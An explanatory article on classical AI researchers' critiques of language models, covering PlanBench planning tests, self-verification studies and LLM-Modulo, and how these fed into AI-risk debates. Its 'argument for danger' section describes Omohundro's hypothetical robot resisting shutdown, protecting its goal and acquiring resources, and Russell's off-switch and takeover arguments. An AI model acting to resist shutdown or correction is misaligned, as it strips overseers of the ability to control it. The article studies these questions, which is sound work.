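# How classical AI researchers' critiques of language models shaped debates over AI risk

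## Who are the classical AI researchers, and what did they think of AI risk before ChatGPT?

Classical AI is the research tradition that builds intelligent systems from explicit models, search and logical inference. It dominated artificial intelligence in the field's first decades and continues in automated planning, knowledge representation and symbolic AI. Between 2022 and 2025, a number of its researchers argued that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, do not reason or plan. People soon took up this argument in a second debate, over whether AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Some who accepted the critique concluded that talk of catastrophe was fantasy, while others grew more worried because companies were deploying systems whose behaviour nobody could guarantee.

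Evidence that language models failed a particular test does not settle whether they could ever pass it, or whether failing it makes them safe. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI researchers had already been arguing about the risk of catastrophe for more than a decade. The people who first warned of it described the danger in terms of goals, plans and rational choice.

### Explicit models, search and inference

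Planning researchers study how a program can find a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into one that meets a goal. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) gives the usual definition of a planning problem as a triple ⟨s₀, g, D⟩, where s₀ is the set of facts true at the start, g is the set of facts that must hold at the end, and D describes the available actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), a list add(a) of facts it makes true, and a list del(a) of facts it makes false. The action is applicable in a state s exactly when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of applicable actions whose final state contains g.

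Blocksworld, the field's standard test domain, shows how this works. Blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can lift a block only if nothing sits on top of it. If the hand puts A on B first, the precondition for lifting B fails, and the hand has to take A off again. The correct plan is to move B onto C and then A onto B. A planner (a program that solves such problems) finds this plan by working through possible actions and the states they lead to.

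People who build these programs care about whether they are sound and complete. A sound planner returns only plans that work, and a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. A planner with both properties can still be slow, because thirty true-or-false facts allow about a billion states. Much of the field's effort goes into searching such spaces without visiting most of the states.

The guarantees also hold only relative to the model, and this is where knowledge representation comes in, the study of how to write down what a system knows so that it can draw conclusions from it. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, called a representation a surrogate, a stand-in inside the machine for things outside it. Surrogates are always imperfect, they argued, so some wrong conclusions about the world are inevitable however good the logic. (The Davis of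 that paper is Randall Davis, not the Ernest Davis who appears below.)

Symbolic AI is the broader family, covering any system that manipulates explicit symbols under stated rules. Its founding program was the Logic Theorist of 1956, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who later proposed that a physical system of symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, credits the tradition with the routine verification of chip designs and provably correct plans for logistics, construction and manufacturing.

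A language model, by contrast, is a very large neural network that engineers train on an enormous body of text until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. To produce an answer, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and starts again. Asked for a Blocksworld plan, it writes something that reads like one, but nothing in the procedure lists the actions, records the current state or tests whether pre(a) ⊆ s. The network may have formed some equivalent during training, and researchers later tested language models on planning to find out whether it had.

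The method plainly lacks a guarantee. Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati explain this in the reasoning chapter of a 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Sound reasoning, they write, yields conclusions that are certain given the premises, while the reasoning of language models has been "of the 'plausible' variety with no guarantees". This leaves open how accurate the models are, since a method without guarantees can still get every question on a test right.

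Five people recur in the debates that followed ChatGPT. Subbarao Kambhampati is a planning researcher at Arizona State University. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who argues for symbolic AI. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, works on commonsense reasoning and often writes with Marcus. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Michael Wooldridge, at Oxford, studies multi-agent systems, in which several programs have to cooperate or bargain.

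### The argument for danger

Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The modern argument for why they might do so dates from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He gave a short version at a 2008 conference, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

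Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether engineers built it from neural nets, theorem provers or anything else. He then borrowed a theorem from economics: an agent either behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. He argued that a system able to modify itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and so would come to resemble the rational agent described in textbooks.

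The disturbing conclusions follow from ordinary means-ends reasoning. A robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot that chooses actions for the sake of playing chess has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Suppose it would reach its goal with probability p if it kept running and with a lower probability q if somebody switched it off. Resisting is the better plan unless the drawbacks of resisting outweigh the benefit of having probability p instead of q. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal, because a change to that goal would lead it to play less chess in future. Space, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them, and it has no reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process unless its goal includes one. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

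In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the argument more careful and split it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be, so a very capable machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with widely different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Bostrom qualified both theses. The first is about what is possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine a chosen goal. In the second, the reason for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. He also defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a system that cannot plan is not intelligent in the sense the argument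 requires. This is one reason findings about planning in language models came to matter so much.

Russell traced the problem to how his own field builds machines. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Planners with a goal and a cost function work this way, as do programs that learn from rewards. The problem is that the objective may not capture everything people want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then he could no longer eat. A delivery planner whose goal covers only parcels and deadlines will rate a plan that blocks a fire exit as highly as one that does not. People can notice and correct a bad goal in a weak machine, but Russell argued that they may have no chance to do so when the machine is more capable than its designers, and that this outcome requires no malice or consciousness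 on the machine's part.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), by a researcher in Utrecht University's project on responsible intelligent systems, raised an objection in equally classical terms. It argued that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined. A chess program cannot consider stealing more computing power, however much it already has, because its search space contains only chess moves.

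The objection is correct about chess programs, and the formal assumptions of classical planning strengthen it. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines classical planning as assuming that the planner knows the whole state, that each action has only one possible outcome and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Such a model includes no one else who could switch the machine off. But Omohundro's robot acts in the world, and his argument applies to a machine whose model includes its own hardware and the people around it. So the objection shows that his argument does not apply to the planners of 2008 or 2018. Whether it applies to a later system depends on what that system can represent and affect.

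Russell's proposed remedy keeps the same framework but makes the machine uncertain about what people want. Let U be the value to a person of some action the machine is considering. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching off has a value of 0. If the machine waits for a person who knows U and will stop a harmful action, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than either alternative. For example, if U is equally likely to be +10 or −20, acting is worth −5, switching off 0, and waiting +5. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, so the problem comes from the fixed, known goal. The calculation assumes that the person judges correctly, and Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems.

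### What the field made of it

Many AI researchers disliked the argument when they heard it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled listeners at his early lectures standing up, red in the face, to object. The field's leadership gave its first considered response in 2009, and it was calmer. Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, had convened a panel to examine what AAAI called "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The panel met at Asilomar in California that February, and its chairs reported in August.

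*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion (computers designing ever more intelligent computers) and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group studying these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Members still saw value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could estimate its likelihood. A separate group worried about misuse, including malicious software that might learn about individuals over long periods and then act against them in secret.

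AI researchers were comfortable partly because their field was advancing at a pace they themselves called somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed over-hyped. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, chiefly because machine perception had begun to work.

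Ernest Davis remained skeptical. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, and disputed several of its assumptions. He wrote that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and that the prediction of a rapid take-off depends on this simplification. He also argued that more intelligence does not always bring more power. A machine might be far more intelligent than humans without dominating them, just as elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. He added that making a machine run faster only saves time.

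The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to control advanced AI, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. Its reply on speed is strong. A machine thinking a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, and an advantage that large is more than a saving of time. Davis's elephant example is harder to answer. MIRI argued that engineered improvements could be much larger than the differences between animals, which is possible, but nobody had measured it.

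Their deeper disagreement was about ethics. Davis thought that teaching a machine what people consider moral is one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need that knowledge anyway, and he saw no technical difficulty in getting it to behave accordingly. He suggested naming a set of admirable dead people and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI replied that a machine could understand a morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

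The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar objection to Bostrom. He thought a program clever enough to subvert human society could not fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell's 2019 reply, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, was similar to MIRI's. He argued that the machine may understand the trouble, but if its objective doesn't take that trouble into account, the trouble won't count against the plan.

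Davis has turned out half right on this point. Vincent Conitzer and Russell, who chaired the ethics and safety chapter of the 2025 AAAI report, observed that developers now steer leading systems partly with plain English instructions, one of which invokes Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as models. They wrote that most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea five years earlier. Davis had proposed something very close to it in 2014. Conitzer and Russell also called current methods of this kind extremely brittle, so MIRI's distinction between understanding and obeying still applies.

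Davis granted that a general artificial intelligence is potentially dangerous, and he wanted ordinary, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons. He proposed building an off switch into every robot where the robot could not reach it. He did not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he added that they need not affect any actual research in the foreseeable future. He disputed that near-omnipotent machines were inevitable, and his argument, like the 2009 panel's, relied on such machines being a long way off.

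### Etzioni's poll

The best-known attempt to count researchers' opinions was also about how far off superintelligence was. In March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers whom it honours for sustained contributions, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. The question, which came with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows, or 41 percent, replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of them expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and 25 percent answered "never".

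Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years", rebutted Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether superintelligence was a threat, and that the same figures could have supported a headline saying that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or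 extremely bad for humanity. His case also did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 that both sides agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, and that time would tell about the rest.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll measured views about timing. A person can expect superintelligence in 2060 and still think it dangerous, as Russell did. Only the quarter who answered "never" gave a reply that bears directly on the danger, because a machine nobody builds cannot harm anyone. Bostrom's figures are also limited, because many of the people he approached did not answer. But the results of a larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 broadly agreed with his. The research group AI Impacts reported that two thirds of respondents thought the problem Russell describes was at least moderately important,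 and that the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at one in twenty.

These camps did not match the division between classical AI and neural networks. Russell and Davis both came from classical AI but disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics Russell answered in 2019 included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, both prominent in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

### An aversion to speculation

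Conitzer and Russell offered an explanation for why so much of the profession had avoided the subject. AI had gone through several "winters", periods when its promises failed and other computer scientists grew suspicious of it. Many machine-learning researchers avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. The community learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. Researchers who worried about harms already visible, such as unfair discrimination by algorithms, found more support in academia. Some of them distrusted talk of extinction because they suspected companies of using it to divert attention.

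Russell is a party to the dispute, and parts of the chapter reflect that. It describes self-preservation and resource acquisition as "logical necessities" for pursuing almost any objective, a stronger claim than any in Bostrom's carefully conditional paper. But the chapter's history fits the record of 2009, when the panel's chairs contrasted non-experts' concerns with scientists' comfort. That history is also a reason to discount the scientists' comfort a little, since a profession that had learned to avoid forecasts may not have examined this one closely.

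Just before ChatGPT, Russell both doubted language models and feared advanced AI. In *If We Succeed*, published in spring 2022, he wrote that the language systems of the day had a brittle and "often parrot-like" understanding, and he thought it overly optimistic to expect that more data and computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI. He expected the field to swing back over the coming decade from deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability. In the same essay, he called solving the control problem an important task and wrote that under the standard model a future in which machines take control was "almost inevitable".

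## What did planning researchers find when they tested language models?

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Kambhampati's group began giving OpenAI's GPT-3 the sort of problems that planning programs solve at the International Planning Competition. Kambhampati recalled in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM that most claims that language models could reason were still anecdotal. Planning was a good way to test those claims because a program can check whether a plan works without relying on human judgement. The group kept testing new models as they appeared. By mid-2024, the best score on ordinary block-stacking problems had risen from about 7 percent to nearly 60 percent, but no model working alone had scored above 9 percent on the same problems with the names changed.

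### Three blocks, two sets of names

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and Kambhampati (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, a set of tutorial slides, reported that language models fell flat on it. The shortest plan has six steps:

1. Unstack C from A.
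2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, and finishing either one first means having to undo it to complete the other. Someone who starts with "A on B" takes C off A, puts it down and stacks A on B, but then has to take A off again before B can go onto C. Someone who starts with "B on C" can do it immediately because both blocks are clear, but then has to take apart the whole tower to move A, which is at the bottom. The plan that works starts the first part by taking C off A, completes the second by putting B on C, and then finishes the first by putting A on B. Finding this plan requires keeping track of how each step affects the others, as well as knowing how to pick up and stack blocks.

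*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a test suite for language models, puts the same problem in other words. It replaces "pick up" with "attack", "put down" with "succumb", "stack" with "overcome" and "unstack" with "feast". A block that sits on another "craves" it. "Province" means clear, "planet" means on the table, "harmony" means the hand is empty, and "pain" means the hand is holding the object. In this version, object c craves object a, objects a and b are planet, objects b and c are province, and there is harmony. The goal is that a craves b and b craves c. The solution is to feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, and overcome a from b.

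A person will probably find this difficult, or translate it back into blocks. A planner doesn't need to translate anything, because it uses the facts only to test whether the current state s contains an action's preconditions, pre(a) ⊆ s, and to update s. Let φ be a renaming that gives every fact its own new name. Then φ(pre(a)) ⊆ φ(s) holds exactly when pre(a) ⊆ s does, and the action leads to the same next state with its facts renamed. Every plan in one version therefore corresponds to a plan of the same length in the other. Drew McDermott, a planning researcher, introduced such obfuscated problems into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the planners did not depend on knowledge of particular domains.

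### How PlanBench works

PlanBench covers two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. Its 600 main Blocksworld problems mostly involve a few blocks, and its 285 Logistics problems require moving packages by truck within cities and by plane between them. Each domain also has two obfuscated versions, one with misleading words like those above and one with random strings of letters and digits. Including all variants, the suite contains about 26,250 prompts.

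A typical prompt states the rules in plain English, including what must be true before each action and what changes after it. It then gives one problem with a plan that solves it, and a new one for the model to solve. Software translates the model's answer into the formal language that planners use, and VAL, a standard plan checker, runs the plan step by step. Any plan that reaches the goal counts, even if it is longer than necessary. In one printed example, GPT-4 passed with a six-step plan where four steps would have been enough.

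PlanBench gives the rules in the prompt, so the model has all the information it needs, and a plausible plan that breaks a rule fails. Earlier tests had often asked for plans in everyday settings such as kitchens without saying exactly which actions were possible, and human judges gave plausible answers the benefit of the doubt.

### The scores before and after renaming

The first results were poor. In February 2023, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that versions of GPT-3 and BLOOM, an openly available model, produced valid plans about 3 percent of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a revised version and obtained the following results on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, when the prompt included one solved example.

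| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 of 600 (1%) | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 (6.8%) | 14 (2.3%) | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 (6.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) | 12 (2%) |

GPT-4 was far better than its predecessors at ordinary Blocksworld, but changing the names used in the problems removed most of the gain. When the prompt contained no solved example, GPT-4 still solved 210 ordinary problems, but only one with misleading names and none with random names. GPT-3.5 mostly answered that the renamed problems had no solution. GPT-4 solved 14 percent of the Logistics problems.

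*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, mid-2024) found the same pattern in five models newer than GPT-4. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, solved 59.3 percent of the ordinary problems without being shown an example, and none of the 600 renamed ones.

GPT-4 also made errors on other PlanBench tasks that don't require searching for a plan. One task gives the model a starting state and a list of legal actions and asks for the state that results. GPT-4 got 31.8 percent of these right. Another task shows a solved problem and then poses the same problem with its goals listed in a different order, so the model could simply copy the example's plan. GPT-4 failed 139 of 600 of these problems.

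### From failed plans to "approximate retrieval"

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) concluded that language models reconstruct a likely continuation word by word, mixing and matching what they absorbed in training. He called this approximate retrieval, in contrast to a database, which returns stored text exactly. Approximate retrieval explains both why the models produce text that nobody wrote before and why they cannot be relied on to repeat even what they have seen.

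His argument from the renamed problems goes as follows. If GPT-4 solved Blocksworld problems by working from the rules in the prompt, new names would make no difference, as they make none to a planner. If it solved them by recalling and blending text about stacking blocks, new names would cut it off from that text and its score would collapse. The score collapsed. (He turned the result into a joke about a rogue GPT-4, which had a career of its own.)

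The experiment establishes that GPT-4's success depended on something other than the logical structure of the problems, because the renaming preserved only that structure. The misleading associations of words like "attack" can't be the main cause of the drop, since random strings lowered its performance at least as much. Its performance was sensitive to wording generally, as it also fell from 206 problems solved to 75 when the researchers kept the familiar names but wrote the problems in the planners' formal notation.

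The evidence that the models rely on retrieval is weaker. Renaming would also hurt a system that used familiar words to build a rough picture of the situation and then reasoned badly about it. The collapse rules out a solver that works reliably from the rules alone, but it leaves open a range of mixtures between that and recall. When the prompt demonstrated how to write out the state before and after every action, GPT-4's score on problems with misleading names rose from 26 to 54 of 600, which fits a mixture better than pure recall of blocks problems. That is still only 9 percent, and imitation of the demonstration may explain part of the gain.

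Valmeekam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. After training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from six, though they called the effect limited. Kambhampati allowed that more training might improve the model's guesses further, but argued that this would only turn planning into memory-based retrieval, not show that the model could plan. If improvement through training counts as retrieval by definition, no score on a familiar kind of problem can count against his theory. Testing it requires tasks like renaming, where retrieval and planning predict different results, and models passing those tests would be evidence against it.

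Kambhampati and colleagues also made an argument that did not rely on test scores. A language model spends the same amount of computation on each word fragment it produces. When asked whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, it answers yes or no as quickly as it answers anything else, even though a correct procedure may have to run indefinitely. They concluded that the model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. The argument holds for an answer given at once. It is less clear for a model that first writes thousands of words of working, since more words mean more computation. Developers took this approach with the reasoning models that arrived later in 2024. In a footnote, the group treated step-by-step prompting as changing the question.

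Kambhampati's wording also varied in strength. In his essay, he described the evidence so far, writing that "nothing that I have read, verified, or done" gave him a compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan. The position paper's title makes the stronger claim that they can't.

### Would people do worse too?

Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each. Thirty-nine of them (78 percent) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. People did much better than GPT-4 on the ordinary version, though 11 of the 50 failed a task the researchers describe as simple.

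There is little evidence on how well people do with the renamed version. Kambhampati's slides report a preliminary study in which five people each tried one problem for a $10 fee, with a $15 bonus for solving it. All five succeeded, but with so small a sample, the true success rate could be not much above half. The slides give no solving times and no results for people without the bonus. Wording such as "feast c from a" very likely slows people down. But even a success rate of one half is more than ten times GPT-4's, and the study showed that people can work from unfamiliar rules when they have a reason to make the effort.

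The people could think before writing anything down, but GPT-4 had to start with the first action because the standard prompt ended where the plan begins. The comparison supports the claim that GPT-4, prompted this way, lacked an ability that people have. It is weaker evidence on whether sensitivity to names is a sign that no reasoning is going on, because nobody measured how much changing the names lowers people's performance.

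### Knowing about plans and making one that works

Many papers from the same period reported that language models could plan. Kambhampati's main reply was that these papers conflated two abilities. One is knowing about plans: which actions exist, what they require, what they bring about, and what the usual recipes are. The other is assembling that knowledge into an executable sequence, in which no step undoes what another needs.

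Language models were very good at listing the actions a plan might need. A model asked for a wedding plan will mention the venue, the guest list and the caterer, but since nobody executes the plan as written, nobody finds out whether the steps conflict. Kambhampati cited a news story about people who bought travel guides generated mostly by language models and found that they could not use them. Classical planners, by contrast, can assemble actions into a plan with guarantees of correctness, but someone has to give them the list of actions first.

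Two experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues partly support this. In the first, they graded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans as if actions never made any fact false, so no step could interfere with another. More plans passed, but about 39 percent still failed to reach the goal even when preconditions were ignored too, so conflict between steps was only part of the problem. In the second, they gave all of GPT-4's plans, correct or not, to LPG, a planner that repairs flaws in a draft plan. LPG took an average of 8.9 search steps with GPT-4's draft, 15.8 with no draft and about 20 with a random one. Some of the saving came from the roughly one-third of GPT-4's drafts that were already correct. The advantage disappeared on renamed problems.

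One of the rival claims that Kambhampati and colleagues examined concerned ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions. ReAct had done well at simulated household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. They replied that these chores mostly involve a single goal and that a wrong move can be reversed. Kambhampati's slides add that ReAct depended on examples that closely resembled the task. When all the examples came from a different chore, the success rate of one version of GPT-3.5 fell from 54 to about 5 percent. Replacing object names with synonyms lowered that version's success rate by only 7 points, but another version's collapsed.

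Kambhampati responded similarly to results from chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model worked solutions with each step explained. Given examples of stacking blocks in alphabetical order, the model solved all 12 new problems of exactly that kind, including some with many more blocks than the examples. Kambhampati attributed this to pattern copying, because the benefit faded as the problems became more general. Where people had guided a model by repeated prompting, he compared it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. A person who knows the right answer and keeps saying "try again" until the model gives it is checking the answers for the model.

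These replies are strong against the claim that a model can produce a correct plan unaided in a domain where steps interfere with one another. They are weaker against the claim that models are useful, because in many real tasks, as in the household example, mistakes can be corrected, and a system that makes and corrects them may finish the task without planning in the strict sense.

### Can a model check its own work?

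Another hope was that models could catch their own mistakes, since for many problems checking an answer is easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Kambhampati's group doubted that this would help a language model, because if the model is retrieving answers instead of computing them, the difficulty of the computation should not affect its performance.

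*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers when colouring 100 small graphs. GPT-4 coloured 16 correctly at the first attempt. When it criticised its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, only one of its final answers was correct. It had produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 cases, but it did not identify any of them as correct and usually reported errors on connections that did not exist.

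On Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite error. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found that it approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. A larger study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), compared several arrangements on 100 problems of each kind, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

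| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | External verifier reports the first error | 25 separate guesses, verifier picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

An external verifier, a separate program that checks answers correctly, improved GPT-4's results on all four tasks. On three of them, GPT-4 did even better when it made 25 independent guesses without feedback and the verifier picked out any that were right. The group inferred that most of the benefit came from many tries and a reliable verifier, and that the content of the criticism hardly mattered. But it did matter in their own Blocksworld tests, where GPT-4 scored 60 percent when told only that its answer was wrong and 87 percent when told what the first error was.

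Kambhampati wrote in his essay that performance "actually worsens" when a model verifies its own answers. Ordinary Blocksworld is also an exception to this finding, since performance there rose from 40 to 55 percent. Extra attempts may account for some of the gain.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Google DeepMind, weakened the general claim further. It used models from October 2024 and a much more explicit checking prompt, which told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test them against the current state and write out the next state. With 16 solved examples and a majority vote over five checks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8 to 89.3 percent on Blocksworld without an external verifier. With a perfect verifier, it reached 91.5 percent. On the researchers' own version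 of the obfuscated problems, it rose from 22.3 to 37.8 percent.

Much of the improvement came from the instructions. On a harder set of problems, simply asking the model to verify the plan raised the score by about one point, while the full procedure raised it by about 24. So GPT-4 did fail to check its own plans in 2023, but that failure was partly specific to the model and to how people had prompted it. Approving bad plans remained the most common error, so the method still could not guarantee that an approved plan was correct.

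### LLM-Modulo

Based on the results in the table above, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model generates candidate plans and something else checks them.

1. A user describes the problem, and the language model helps fill in what the description leaves out.
2. The model proposes a candidate plan.
3. The model, or another program, translates the plan into the format that each verifier needs.
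4. A set of verifiers, which the group calls critics, examines the plan. Some check hard requirements such as preconditions, timing and budget. Others judge matters of style, and these may themselves be language models.
5. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. If not, a controller collects the objections and sends them to the model as a new prompt, and the loop goes back to step 2.

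People take no part in the loop itself, which avoids the Clever Hans problem. An expert helps write the domain model once, and the user settles the details of each problem once.

The system is sound if its hard critics are, because it outputs only plans they approve. It is not complete, because the language model may never propose a workable plan. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the basic loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed at the first attempt, with VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 problems in Blocksworld and 35 of 50 in Logistics, but only 5 of 50 in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, where its guesses were seldom close.

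Kambhampati and colleagues conceded a large role to language models in their LLM-Modulo proposal, and complained of "unwarranted pessimism" among researchers who used them only to translate English into formal notation for a planner. In LLM-Modulo, the models also supply ideas, help to write the domain model, suggest which critics a task needs and stand in for human taste. The group compared this arrangement to FunSearch, which had found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaGeometry, which had solved olympiad geometry problems. Both Google DeepMind systems pair a language model with a program that checks its suggestions. People are less reliable than such programs at checking suggestions. The 48 volunteers who received GPT-4's suggestions for Blocksworld problems did no better than the 49 who worked alone, and three of the 48 accepted wrong suggestions.

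The group also admitted that a conventional planner may be orders of magnitude cheaper for problems it can handle. The case for LLM-Modulo rests on problems that no planner accepts as stated, such as a travel benchmark whose requests mix budgets, preferences and common sense in ordinary English. With GPT-3.5, the best earlier prompting methods had solved 0.7 percent of the benchmark. Adding automated critics raised the success rate about sixfold, but it stayed under 5 percent. Someone also has to write the critics for such domains, and a plan that satisfies them all can still be unsafe in ways they don't check.

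## What did advocates of symbolic AI say language models lacked?

Planning tests measured a single ability. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers from knowledge representation and symbolic AI made a broader complaint. They said that language models have no explicit store of facts that people can check or correct, no stable model of the world, no reliable way to generalise beyond their training examples, and no deductions that anyone can audit. A system can lack one of these and still have another. A pocket calculator, for example, has no model of the world but can multiply numbers it has never processed before.

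### Facts that people can check and correct

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) gave an example of what happens when developers train a system to be plausible instead of correct. A doctor who had received an unexpected answer from ChatGPT asked for a reference and got one to an article that did not exist, although the medical journal was real and the people listed had published in it. A language model holds whatever it has learned in billions of numerical settings, so nobody can directly look up a fact, see where it came from and delete it if it is wrong. The facts are not reliably consistent with each other either. Lenat and Marcus got one answer from ChatGPT that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then another that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

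Doug Lenat had spent four decades on the opposite approach. His program, Cyc, draws conclusions from tens of millions of statements that its staff wrote by hand in formal logic. To decide what to write, they took ordinary sentences and asked what a reader must already know to understand them. For example, a sentence might describe someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers can tell that the head is the horse's because animals have heads and barns don't, so Cyc needs statements of those facts. Most of the statements hold only by default, and specific ones override general ones. If Cyc has been told that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, it will conclude that Fred, who lives in Vitoria, probably speaks Basque. It can display the arguments on both sides and the origin of every fact in them, so anyone who finds a mistake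 knows which statement to change.

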